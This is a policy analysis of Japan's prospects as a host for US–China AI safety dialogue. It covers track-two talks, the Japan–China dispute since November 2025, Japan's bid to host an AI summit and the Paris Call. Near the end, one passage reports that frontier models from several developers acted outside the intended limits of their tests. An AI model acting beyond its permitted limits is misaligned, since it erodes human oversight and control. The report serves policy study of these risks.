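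This is encouraging for Japan, since Thailand and Italy are also US allies. A series that alternated between Tokyo and Shanghai would be easier for Chinese participants than one based permanently in Japan. But it would work only if both governments kept allowing visits, and the Tokyo–Beijing Forum, which also alternated between the two countries, stopped meeting when relations broke down.

### An institute on neutral ground

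Some people want a permanent institution instead of a series of meetings. At the UN conference in Geneva in 2026, Edelman heard calls for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and others have proposed one modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. A closer precedent for joint research between rivals is the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), which American and Soviet scientists helped set up in Austria in 1972.

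The idea came from President Lyndon Johnson's administration in the 1960s. After years of negotiation, scientific bodies from twelve countries, including Japan, signed the founding charter in London in October 1972. Austria, a neutral country, provided a former imperial palace in Laxenburg, near Vienna.

The members of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) were academies and similar organisations, not governments, so East Germany could join even though the United States did not yet recognise it. The Americans and the Soviets paid equal shares, larger than anyone else's. A Soviet official, Jermen Gvishiani, chaired the council, and an American professor, Howard Raiffa, was the first director. These arrangements made it hard for either superpower to claim that the other had bought or captured the institute, a suspicion that hurt Pugwash.

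The researchers worked on civilian problems that industrial countries shared, such as energy, food and pollution. European governments used IIASA's computer model of acid rain when they negotiated cuts in sulphur emissions in 1994.

But neutral ground did not protect IIASA from its members' politics. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration, suspicious of Soviet espionage, ended US government support. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the US membership and relied largely on private money. An AI institute would face the same danger, probably sooner, because frontier AI is much more sensitive than acid rain and private companies own most of the leading models. It would have to concentrate on something like methods for testing models and leave building them to others. Japan could help found and fund such an institute without hosting it, as it did with IIASA.

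### Topics that suit both sides

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for subjects that Americans and Chinese could usefully discuss. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 from China and 14 from the United States, including laws, technical standards and company papers. Researchers who read both languages coded 430 passages by the type of risk or the approach to governance and then judged how much the two countries' views overlapped.

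They found strong overlap on two risks: users knowing too little about the AI systems they deal with, and systems not working reliably. Both countries also wanted to use AI to improve safety and to consult companies and outside experts. Overlap was moderate on bias, cybersecurity, dangerous capabilities, and testing and registering models, and weak on privacy, legal liability and the disclosure of information.

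The details of the moderate group matter most for safety talks. Both sides worried about AI and chemical weapons, but a Chinese state think tank treated hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography, while American officials asked how much a model would add to what an attacker could already do. Experts could argue productively about this difference because the two approaches lead to different tests.

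Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that governments discuss how to test for dangerous capabilities and how to keep model weights away from criminals and terrorists. They thought standards bodies should deal with ordinary product safety, such as reliability. As topics for track-two talks, they suggested registration systems, thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model, and using AI to make other AI systems safer.

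These results warrant some caution. Much of the American material came from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. The researchers settled disagreements about coding through discussion and did not measure how often they agreed. They also acknowledged that dialogue is not always most valuable where the two sides share common ground. Americans and Chinese can easily agree that AI should be reliable, so they may gain little from meeting in Geneva to discuss it. Several of the researchers work for organisations that promote AI safety, and Siddiqui's employer runs the International Dialogues.

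Views have changed since 2024. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that the major powers are beginning to agree on catastrophic risks, where Siddiqui and colleagues found only moderate overlap. If so, dangerous capabilities may now be a better subject for talks than the safer topics at the top of their list.

### Do unofficial talks achieve anything?

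Chinese and Western groups held a dozen track 1.5 and track-two discussions on AI between 2023 and September 2026, according to a column in Jewish World Review. Sceptics can reasonably ask what these talks achieved, and Hass has heard doubts about such dialogues both inside and outside government.

Part of the problem may be who attends. Xu and Sun (2024) complained in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* that most participants in track-two talks on AI were foreign policy and military people, with few scientists or company staff. They argued that the talks therefore concentrated on geopolitics and neglected technical questions. Sun was close to the process, as a member of the Tsinghua centre who later joined its delegation in Geneva. The 2026 Singapore meeting addressed much of this criticism.

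Edelman defends unofficial talks on the grounds that officials have too little time to develop ideas themselves. A government can let outsiders spend 100 hours on a problem, adopt the ideas it likes and deny any connection with the rest. The best example is probably Craig Mundie's work as a go-between before the September 2026 talks. China's AI safety body was also built by what Singer and colleagues call an internationally connected group of policy entrepreneurs. They built it after the Bletchley summit and the founding of the first Western safety institutes, so it is hard to know how much unofficial talks contributed.

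The other objection is that talks leak useful knowledge. An American who explains how to find a hidden capability in a model may also be explaining how to use it. Bengio and colleagues partly agreed in 2025, warning that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former US officials reply that information flows in both directions and that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a good argument for American participation but awkward to make in public, because it gives Beijing a reason to send people who know less. It would be especially awkward in Tokyo, where Chinese participants would already wonder whether Japan was passing what they said to the United States, its ally.

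Most defenders of track two talks, including Hass, Edelman and Singer, also organise or take part in them. Still, the talks cost little, and a narrow agenda can keep out the most dangerous details. The case for holding more of them rests on officials occasionally getting a better idea or a faster introduction than they otherwise would, not on every meeting changing a policy.

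## The Japan–China dispute since November 2025

On 7 November 2025, less than a month after becoming prime minister, Sanae Takaichi suggested in parliament that Japan might respond with force if China attacked Taiwan. China demanded that she retract the remark, discouraged travel to Japan, restricted trade and called off meetings. A year later it was still refusing to hold talks with the Japanese government, so Chinese officials are very unlikely to come to Japan for AI safety talks at the moment. It is harder to say whether Chinese academics would come, since a few delegations have kept visiting.

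### The remark and the two governments' positions

Security laws passed in 2015 let Japan use force to help another country if an attack on that country creates a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan, even if nobody has attacked Japan itself. Takaichi applied this term to Taiwan in a budget committee. She said an emergency there involving "battleships and the use of force" could threaten Japan's survival "any way you slice it", according to the translation in DW's *Japan urges China to scale back response in Taiwan row*.

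Earlier Japanese governments had been deliberately vague about when Japan might act in a conflict over Taiwan (Jiji Press, *FOCUS*, 2025). *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations* (Johnson and Yoshida, The Japan Times, 2026) reports that Takaichi was the first sitting prime minister to describe a specific case. Her example was a Chinese naval blockade of Taiwan.

China has often sent people to countries that have defence treaties with the United States, but this dispute is hard to separate from Japan's alliance with the United States. Takaichi had described a situation in which Japanese forces might support American ones against China, according to *Takaichi leaves China without summit with Xi on APEC sidelines*, a Kyodo report in Japan Today.

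China claims Taiwan as its territory and regards the remark as interference in its internal affairs. On 17 November 2025 foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that Takaichi had seriously damaged the political foundation of relations and should retract the remark. Michigan Public's *Tensions flare between Japan and China over PM Takaichi's Taiwan remarks* (2025) reports that Mao also said Premier Li Qiang had no plans to meet Takaichi.

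China's position had hardly changed a year later. Guo Jiakun, another spokesman, blamed Japan entirely and accused it of "evading and dodging the issue", according to Global Times' *Japan still going in circles, failing to correct mistakes, Chinese FM says* (2026). He wanted Japan to correct its words and actions on Taiwan, adopt a correct attitude to history, and develop an objective view of China. Japan could meet the first demand by withdrawing the remark. The other two are so broad that Beijing can decide when Japan has met them, so it could end the dispute early or continue it after a retraction.

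On 10 November 2025, Takaichi refused to retract the remark, telling the same committee that it was in line with the government's conventional position (Jiji Press' *Takaichi Declines to Withdraw Remark over Taiwan Contingency* (2025)). But she conceded that she should "refrain from making explicit remarks" about particular scenarios, according to Asia News Network's *Japan PM Takaichi reflects on Taiwan comments* (2025). A week later, Japan sent a senior envoy to Beijing to explain that its policy had not changed.

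In November 2026 Takaichi told reporters there had been "no change whatsoever" to the position Japan took in 1972, when it established diplomatic relations with China. In that year's communiqué, Japan said it "fully understands and respects" Beijing's view that Taiwan is part of China, according to Reuters' *From tarmac to APEC summit table, Japan's PM cuts a lonely figure* (2026). This wording does not say that Japan agrees with that view. Takaichi also declined to say whether Japan would intervene over Taiwan, calling the question hypothetical. The dispute probably would not have arisen if she had given that answer a year earlier.

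### Travel warnings, cancelled meetings and export bans

China began by discouraging travel to Japan. In mid-November 2025, its foreign ministry advised citizens against visiting. On 16 November, its education ministry told people planning to study there to be cautious, citing worsening public security, according to The Star's *Major Chinese universities halt exchange programmes to Japan amid diplomatic row* (2026).

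Chinese airlines then cancelled 1,900 flights to Japan scheduled for December, more than 40% of the total (The Standard's *More than 1900 flights from China to Japan canceled in Dec*). About 348,700 people from mainland China travelled to Japan that month, roughly 40% fewer than a year earlier, according to Japanese immigration statistics reported by China Daily. In January 2026 China's foreign ministry issued another warning, and airlines cancelled 47.2% of flights from the mainland. Hundreds of thousands of Chinese people still made the trip, which the government had advised against but not forbidden.

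Cultural exchanges stopped within weeks. Venues in major Chinese cities cancelled about a dozen concerts with Japanese musicians. A promoter quoted in The Standard's *China scraps concerts with Japanese musicians as diplomatic tensions mount* said plain-clothes police interrupted a jazz band's sound check in Beijing to tell the venue owner that no Japanese musicians could perform. A group of 16 students and teachers from Wuxi cancelled a trip to their sister city near Tokyo, and Chinese hosts called off a two-week visit to Shanghai by 20 high school students from Okinawa.

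The cancellation that matters most for hosting was that of the 2025 summit with China and South Korea, which Japan was due to host. China postponed it along with other planned meetings of the three countries, arguing that Takaichi's remarks had "damaged the foundation and atmosphere" of their cooperation, according to The Star's *Beijing freezes Japan youth exchange programmes over Takaichi Taiwan row* (2025). South Korea lost its meeting even though it had not caused the dispute, and American officials invited to AI talks in Tokyo would run the same risk.

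The dispute also disrupted business contacts. Japan's main business associations postponed a visit to Beijing planned for 20 January 2026, the first such postponement since 2012, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Biz Delegation Postpones Beijing Visit* (2025). The Tokyo–Beijing Forum had already been put on hold at the Chinese organiser's request.

China also brought back a ban on Japanese seafood and restricted exports to Japan of rare earths and items with both civilian and military uses. Exports of yttrium oxide, a rare-earth compound, fell from 887 tons in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tons in the same months of 2026, according to Chinese customs data cited by Johnson and Yoshida.

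On 24 February 2026 China's commerce ministry put 40 Japanese organisations on two lists. It banned exports of dual-use items to 20 of them and ordered exporters to stop deals already under way. Exports of these items to the other 20 require a separate licence each time, written pledges, and strict checks on who will use the goods and for what. Both lists include universities, according to *中国当局が日本企業・大学等を「輸出規制管理リスト」(計 20 団体)、及び「注視リスト」(計 20 団体)に掲載（速報）* (2026) by CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises on export controls. The Japanese government protested and asked China to withdraw the measures.

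An organiser choosing a campus for AI talks would need to check these lists. China's controls on dual-use items cover technology as well as goods, so a Chinese engineer explaining a technique at a listed university might need a licence. Japan's export controls could restrict what its researchers tell Chinese participants. A private conference centre would avoid some of these problems, though each participant's nationality and employer would still matter.

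### Where relations stood in early December 2026

In October 2026 Takaichi called China an important neighbour in a policy speech, and experts thought both governments were testing whether they could repair relations, according to CNA's *Decoding Japan PM Takaichi’s ‘important neighbour’ message to China* (2026). But on 7 November Jiji Press' *1 Year On, China Maintains Hard-Line Stance against Japan* (2026) reported that Beijing was still refusing intergovernmental dialogue, despite some softening. The next day Jiji Press' *1 Year On, Hopes Fading for Early Japan-China Summit* (2026) described Japan's approach as waiting for the situation to cool down.

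Takaichi travelled to Shenzhen for the APEC summit on 18 and 19 November, her first visit to China since the dispute began. She and Xi shook hands twice but held no talks. Xi did not appear to reply when she spoke to him, according to Japan Today. She later said she had thanked him for the invitation, among other things.

Takaichi's reception was cool. Xi welcomed Trump in person, with music and cheering crowds, and dancers greeted the president of the Philippines, which has its own bitter disputes with China. A foreign ministry official greeted Takaichi with a handshake, and the next day she sat near the end of the summit table. Her only bilateral meeting was with Vladimir Putin. China and Japan both played down her treatment. A Chinese spokesperson said that China had made appropriate arrangements for everyone, and Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said that the hosts had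 shown Takaichi the customary courtesies.

Like Xi at the G20 in Osaka, Takaichi could attend because her country was a member. The two leaders were in the same building but did not negotiate.

A week later a Chinese defence ministry spokesman accused Japan of trying to expand its military presence in the South China Sea. Japanese and Chinese experts met in Shanghai at the end of the month, but their governments had not resumed dialogue.

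Some Japanese politicians want to do more than wait. On 4 December Takeshi Iwaya, a former foreign minister, said that Japan had caused the deterioration and that it must not only keep the door to dialogue open but also "go and knock on the door", as quoted in Xinhua's *Japan caused ties with China to deteriorate* (2026). Xinhua, a Chinese state agency, had an obvious interest in publicising his criticism. Still, AI safety might be a fairly low-risk subject for such an approach, because discussing how to test models would not require either government to change its position on Taiwan.

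### Who could still come to a meeting in Japan

Chinese officials would almost certainly not come to Japan for AI safety talks, at least if the Japanese government sends the invitation. A government that refuses dialogue with Japan has little reason to let its officials attend as guests. This rules out track one talks and makes track 1.5 talks very difficult, because officials need permission to travel to those too. An organiser could perhaps invite diplomats from the Chinese embassy in Tokyo, since a Chinese embassy official attended the Northeast Asia dialogue in Singapore in 2025, but they would be of little help in comparing ways to test frontier models.

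University scholars face pressure from their employers. By spring 2026 several major Chinese universities, including Fudan University in Shanghai, had stopped sending exchange students to Japan. "Each institution is following the government's wishes," a source at a Beijing university said, according to The Star. One graduate student offered to sign a statement accepting full responsibility for her safety, but her university still cancelled her place at a Tokyo law school. Students who arrange and pay for their own studies do not seem to face the same restriction.

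The suspensions affect dozens of partnerships with Japanese institutions, according to AcademicJobs' *Japan-China University Exchange Suspensions*, which cites the Asahi Shimbun. But they concern student programmes, which can last months. Letting a professor attend a three-day workshop is a smaller risk for the university, though probably a more visible one if the workshop is about AI and Americans are there.

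The International Conference on Neural Information Processing (ICONIP), an AI conference, had to deal with this problem almost immediately because it took place in Okinawa from 20 to 24 November 2025, days after China's travel warning. On 14 November, ICONIP 2025's *No-Show Policy Announcement* (2025) required at least one author of every accepted paper to attend in person. Three days later, the organisers published a notice for people coming from China.

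ICONIP 2025's *Regarding travel from China* (2025) encouraged Chinese participants to come "unless it is prohibited by your institute or legal agency" and pointed them to a fallback policy for papers whose authors could not present on site. The organisers added that nobody had reported aggression towards Chinese people in Okinawa. They also had the support of Chinese board members of the Asia Pacific Neural Network Society, the academic body behind the conference.

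Scientists in China were willing to back a conference in Japan at the height of the dispute, which is encouraging, but it is unclear how many Chinese authors stayed away. The fallback policy would also be less useful for confidential talks than for a conference. An author can present a finished paper remotely without losing much, but people are less likely to discuss a model's weaknesses over a video link that others could record.

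Some Chinese academic groups have travelled to Japan since then. On 21 May 2026, Chinese students who had done well in a Japanese-language presentation contest visited the Tokyo University of Foreign Studies and met its president (TUFS's *Delegation from the Chang'an Cup Chinese University Students' Japanese Presentation Contest* (2026)). A list of university news from NIAD, a Japanese higher education agency, includes a visit to Shinshu University by a delegation from a regional institute of Tsinghua University. Many of the Chinese experts who take part in AI dialogues are based at Tsinghua. These visits show that travel is possible, but neither involved Americans or a politically sensitive subject.

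Beijing can also discourage attendance without banning travel. In March 2026 the China Association for Science and Technology, a national body for scientists, stopped funding trips to that year's NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and withdrew some recognition from papers accepted there. The dispute with NeurIPS was not about Japan. The association wanted to support conferences that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars", according to its *Statement* (2026). Similar pressure could keep Chinese scholars away from a meeting in Tokyo, even if the organisers paid for their flights, because their careers depend on institutions at home.

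The position of company researchers is the least clear. Staff from Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies contributed to the Singapore meeting in May 2026, so their employers will sometimes let them discuss AI safety abroad. Companies do not depend on university exchange agreements, and they have commercial reasons to stay in touch with Japan. Japanese companies also have reasons to keep their ties with China. Johnson and Yoshida report that in an October 2026 survey by PwC Japan, 49% planned to maintain their existing operations there, up from 39% a year earlier. But a Chinese AI developer needs its government's goodwill for much more important things than a workshop, so it would probably ask Beijing before sending staff to Japan.

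Japan has also become more careful about Chinese visitors. *US's shadow looms over Japan-China academic exchanges* (University of Marburg, 2026) describes how Japanese institutions increasingly see academic cooperation with China as a security risk, partly because of American ideas about export controls and sensitive technology. Japan has not copied the more politicised American style of enforcement, but a Chinese specialist in AI and cyberattacks might still need clearance from both a cautious Japanese university and a nervous Chinese one.

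### How Beijing might see a Japanese organiser

Recent Chinese complaints about Japan mostly concern Taiwan, history and rearmament, so AI does not seem to be the main grievance. When a state newspaper attacked the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026, it mostly criticized the United States. At least one Chinese scholar, Zhu Rongsheng, has seen Japan as a useful partner on AI. But he proposed joint principles for East Asia, which did not involve meeting the Americans in Japan, and he did so two years before the dispute.

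Chinese officials are openly suspicious of research connected to the Japanese state. On 26 November 2026 Chen Xi, the defence ministry spokesman, attacked a report on China by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. He said the report justified interference in the South China Sea "under the guise of academic research", according to Xinhua's *Japan disrupts peace, tranquility in Asia-Pacific* (2026). The institute was easy to attack because it belongs to Japan's defence ministry. But that ministry also sits on the council of Japan's AI Safety Institute, so Chen could make a similar accusation about any workshop the AI Safety Institute organised.

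### Will it pass, as in 2010 and 2012?

Optimists can point to two earlier disputes over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims as the Diaoyu. In September 2010 Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat after it collided with coast guard vessels near the islands. China suspended high-level contacts, and Japan released the captain later that month. In November, about ten weeks after the dispute began, President Hu Jintao came to Yokohama for an APEC summit and met Japan's prime minister.

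The second dispute lasted much longer. In September 2012 the Japanese government bought three of the islands from a private owner, and protests broke out across China. Xi and Prime Minister Shinzo Abe first met in November 2014, 26 months after the purchase. China, Japan and South Korea held no three-way summit between May 2012 and November 2015. Ordinary travel recovered sooner. Japan received about 1.4 million visitors from China in 2012, 1.3 million in 2013 and 2.4 million in 2014. Visitor numbers are only a rough guide to academic exchanges, but they suggest that scholars may be able to resume visits before ministers do.

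The current dispute has already lasted longer than the one in 2010. If it followed the course of the 2012 dispute, the two leaders would next hold formal talks in about January 2028, but there are reasons to expect something worse. According to a source quoted in The Star, China made no notable move to suspend study programmes in 2012, so it has gone further this time in the area that matters most for unofficial talks. The Lowy Institute's *When it comes to Japan, China finds it hard to think straight*, published in November 2026, argues that Beijing still will not back down. Takaichi won an election by a landslide in February 2026, and ChinaFile's *Is There An Off-Ramp for China and Japan?* (2026) saw little prospect of a softer line soon afterwards.

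The second dispute ended in a more encouraging way. Japan kept the islands it had bought. Days before Xi and Abe met in 2014, their governments published a short text acknowledging that they had different views about the tensions around the islands, which let each claim that it had conceded nothing important. A similar text might let Takaichi avoid a retraction while giving China some new assurance about Taiwan, although Beijing may be less flexible about Taiwan than about uninhabited islands.

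The dispute probably rules Japan out as a host for officials for another year or more, but not permanently. Unofficial talks may become possible earlier. Until then, a Japanese foundation could help pay for meetings in Singapore or Seoul and send its own experts, which would let Chinese participants get to know the organisers without visiting Japan. If student exchanges resumed, that would be a good sign that universities felt free to let their staff travel too. For official talks, the best test would be the postponed summit between Japan, China and South Korea, because China would have to send its premier to Japan.

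## Japan's bid to host an AI summit

Takaichi wants Japan to host one of the international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Three American allies, Britain, South Korea and France, have hosted summits, and China sent representatives to all three. A summit in Japan could therefore bring American and Chinese officials to the same event, if Beijing's dispute with Tokyo had eased enough by then. Japan has not secured a date, and in early 2026 its officials were planning for 2028 or later.

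### The bid so far

On 19 December 2025, Takaichi first told ministries to work towards an AI summit. She wanted officials and researchers from around the world to discuss the risks of AI, among other subjects, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan*. She also said that AI "will dictate our national power" and called for a "counteroffensive" in the field.

Officials set out their reasons a few weeks later in slides from Japan's Cabinet Office, *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*. They wanted to raise Japan's international standing, spread the Hiroshima AI Process, and attract foreign companies, talent and investment, especially in robotics and AI for science. They cited the contest between the United States and China as a reason for Japan to show leadership, but did not suggest using the summit to bring the two together.

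On 10 July 2026 Takaichi told her AI minister, Kimi Onoda, to work promptly with other countries to arrange an early summit in Japan, according to the Prime Minister's Office. By 22 October a different minister, Furukawa, was in charge of reviewing the AI law and strengthening the safety institute. The chief cabinet secretary's published instructions that day (Prime Minister's Office) did not mention the summit, so it is unclear who now leads the bid.

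The clearest foreign support has come from Germany. When Chancellor Friedrich Merz visited Tokyo on 28 October, he and Takaichi agreed to start a high-level dialogue on AI and to "coordinate efforts toward holding an AI summit in Japan", in her words, quoted in News On Japan's *Japan and Germany Agree to Launch New AI Dialogue Framework*. This support is helpful but vague, and Germany alone cannot give Japan a place in the series. Neither the US nor the Chinese government seems to have responded publicly.

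Switzerland has said it will host the summit in 2027, so the Cabinet Office was aiming for 2028 at the earliest. Officials had heard that other countries were also considering a bid, but did not name them. The officials had not yet settled the budget, city, agenda or guest list.

Japan has not treated the earlier summits as a priority. It sent a parliamentary vice-minister, a junior political appointee, to each of the first three. Prime Minister Takaichi addressed the fourth, in New Delhi, by video (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Video Message by Prime Minister TAKAICHI at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Other governments might reasonably send people of similar rank to a summit in Japan, although Beijing may not want to send anyone above a vice-minister anyway.

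### The Paris Call of November 2026

Takaichi repeated her aim on 9 November 2026 at a meeting on AI security hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. Speaking online, she warned about AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). She also linked the summit to an "evolved free and open Indo-Pacific", a reference to a Japanese foreign policy strategy that Beijing has long seen as an attempt to contain China. This was an unhelpful way to promote a summit that China might attend.

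The meeting adopted a declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format. They also supported rapid alerts about serious incidents and confidential channels for whistleblowers.

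Developers made their own promises, including to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. These promises are more specific than most of the Hiroshima code. But the signatories set no common limit on acceptable risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the text was too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

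US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not.

It is unclear whether Japan signed the Paris declaration, because official lists conflict. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), on the Dutch government's website, Government.nl, names Japan among nine countries. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names only six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The declaration was still open to new endorsements, according to the Canadian page.

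The Dutch list appeared about ten hours after Canada last changed its own, so Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone may have joined overnight. However, Stanciuc still counted six countries on the evening of 10 November, and the next day Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported that Takaichi had not signed. The Dutch list also leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese developer on the Canadian list, so it is not just an updated version of that list.

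If Japan did stay out, its reasons are unclear. The obstacle may have been the passage committing signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise. Japan's AI law, which the government is still reviewing, contains no such standards for frontier models. Tokyo may also just have needed more time to approve the text. A prospective summit host would normally want to be seen supporting a declaration like this, especially one that credits the Hiroshima process with laying some of the groundwork.

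### What happened at Bletchley

The first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, is the best precedent for a summit in Japan. Although Britain is an American ally, it invited China. The invitation was controversial at home, and former prime minister Liz Truss asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw it. Sunak argued that no serious strategy for AI could ignore the world's leading AI powers.

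The United States sent Vice President Kamala Harris, and China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. Wu told the opening session that all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size. Alibaba and Tencent also sent people.

China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. The declaration did not require anyone to change a law or test a model. It required little of the two countries, as did the G20 principles they endorsed in Japan in 2019, but it dealt much more directly with frontier AI.

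On the second day of the British summit, Sunak met a smaller group of governments and companies, without China, to discuss testing models before release. The United States, Japan and Singapore were among the governments that supported the resulting plan. Britain therefore got China's signature on a general statement but excluded it from the discussion of testing, the subject American and Chinese specialists most need to discuss. This probably reassured Washington and Sunak's critics, but Japan would need a different arrangement if it wanted its summit to help with US–China safety talks.

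Britain also had working relations with China. Its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, had visited Beijing two months earlier. Takaichi cannot currently get China to hold talks with her government, which is a much bigger handicap than being a US ally, as Britain also was.

### The summits since Bletchley

The table shows how the United States and China have taken part in the series. The ranks for the first three summits are from the Cabinet Office's comparison of who attended in person.

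| Date | Place | Host country | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park | Britain, US ally | Vice president; signed | Vice minister; signed |
| May 2024 | Seoul | South Korea, US ally, with Britain | Deputy special envoy; signed | Nobody of ministerial rank; did not sign |
| February 2025 | Paris | France, US ally | Vice president; did not sign | Vice-premier; signed |
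| February 2026 | New Delhi | India, US partner | Signed | Signed |
| 2027 (planned) | Switzerland | Neutral | | |

China's participation in the summits has varied a lot, but the host's alliances do not explain the variation. South Korea and France are both US allies, yet China sent nobody of ministerial rank to Seoul and nine months later sent a vice-premier to Paris, its most senior representative at any of the first three summits. India's summit is also an encouraging precedent for Japan, because China signed its declaration despite a territorial dispute with India that turned deadly in 2020.

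The United States has caused hosts as much trouble as China has. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, and the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that more than 60 countries and regions supported. A year later the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, which contained no concrete commitments.

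In the three years since Bletchley, the summits have also become larger and broader. About 90 governments sent representatives to Paris, and the Indian summit's themes included skills, science and fair access to AI as well as safety. This makes it easier for the United States and China to attend but leaves less time to discuss dangerous models. A Japanese summit designed to attract investment would probably continue the trend.

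### Other forums competing for attention

By 2028 Japan would also have to explain why governments needed another AI summit. The United Nations plans a second session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York in 2027, after the first in Geneva. The United States, China and Japan can all take part as UN members, without an invitation. But China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, and Trump rejects global regulation. The dialogue is also a poor place to compare sensitive tests, because every member is entitled to speak. Japan treats the UN as one useful forum among several and has put more effort into the G7 and the Hiroshima process.

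At an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in the city, and a 13-point action plan that stressed support for developing countries and governance under the UN (Cabinet Office). The United States is very unlikely to join an AI body based in Shanghai, and Japan would find it hard to join without the United States. If Japan presented its summit as an alternative to the Chinese organisation, Beijing would have a good reason to stay away.

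The G7 has the opposite membership problem, since it includes the United States and Japan but not China. Its digital ministers met online on 20 October 2026 to discuss frontier AI, with France as chair. According to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (Akinai, 2026), the chair's statement covered cyberattacks, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. Ministers discussed what developers could do about these risks before and after release, and agreed that the G7 needed to coordinate how it shares information about incidents. They also considered a dedicated high-level group for serious, fast-moving events, but did not decide to create one.

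Japan's communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, supported this work and offered to share the G7's values more widely through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group. Akinai points out that Japan benefits when the G7 builds on existing frameworks, because Japan then keeps the influence it gained in 2023. That is a good argument for Japan's role in the G7, but promoting the G7's values is unlikely to bring Chinese officials to talks in Tokyo.

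The G20, which already includes the United States, China and Japan, could become the most serious competitor to Japan's bid. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the group in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). If Britain succeeded, Japan could still host a summit on putting the standards into practice, but China would have less need to attend.

### Whom to invite

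Japan could most easily invite the Friends Group, but that would exclude China. If Japan wants China to come, it should probably think first about who sends the invitation. If Beijing accepted one from Takaichi, it would be honouring a prime minister it is refusing to deal with. By 2028 Japan might have a different prime minister or have repaired relations with China, but it cannot plan on either.

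A co-host could help Japan. Britain and South Korea ran the Seoul summit together, and India co-chaired the one in Paris. Singapore would be a better partner than Germany for talks that include China, since Chinese institutions already help plan Singapore's scientific meetings. Japan could likewise offer Chinese experts a part in planning the agenda, which would matter to the Chinese government because it objects to rules written without it.

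Inviting ministers and officials rather than national leaders would let China send a vice minister, as it did to Bletchley, without anyone having to arrange or avoid a meeting between Xi and Japan's leader. Japan would gain less prestige from such a summit, though, and prestige is one of its main reasons for hosting.

The Trump administration would care less about the summit's location than about its agenda. A focus on UN governance or new regulation would probably put it off, while sessions on innovation and cyberattacks would appeal to it. A summit held after Trump's term ends in January 2029 would involve a different administration, whose preferences nobody can predict.

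### Whether Taiwan takes part

Inviting Taiwan's government would almost certainly keep China away. Beijing objects to Taiwan taking part in official international meetings as if it were a country, and would be particularly sensitive about an invitation from Japan after Takaichi's remark. Taiwan did not sign the Bletchley Declaration, so Japan could leave it out without breaking precedent.

But leaving Taiwan out has drawbacks. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and many politicians in Takaichi's party are friendly to Taiwan. Some members of the US Congress would also criticise the exclusion, though the administration seems unlikely to make its attendance depend on whether Taiwan is invited.

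APEC offers a possible compromise on Taiwan, which takes part as "Chinese Taipei" because APEC's members are economies and not necessarily states. Hu Jintao attended the 2010 summit in Yokohama even though a Taiwanese envoy was there. But Beijing accepted that formula for APEC long ago and would have no obligation to accept it for an AI summit. A safer option would be to invite engineers from Taiwanese chip companies to an industry event separate from the intergovernmental sessions. Even that might not work if organisers listed the engineers under the name of a country.

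### What the text could say about human control

Human control is a promising subject for a joint text because in Lima both governments accepted it for nuclear weapons, and in Shenzhen Xi called for AI to stay "under human control".

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot have all recently acted outside the intended limits of their tests, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. These incidents have made loss of control a more concrete problem for both the United States and China, and neither government could easily dismiss it as only the other's.

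Agreement would depend on keeping the text short. China would probably welcome Xi's phrase and a reference to the UN's role, but would resist endorsing the Hiroshima code, with its language about democratic values. The United States would object to a central role for the UN or to anything resembling global regulation. It did not join the Paris Call, an appeal for developers to follow safety standards under the oversight of national authorities. Including military AI would be riskier still, since China has not confirmed Bessent's account of what Trump and Xi agreed about it.

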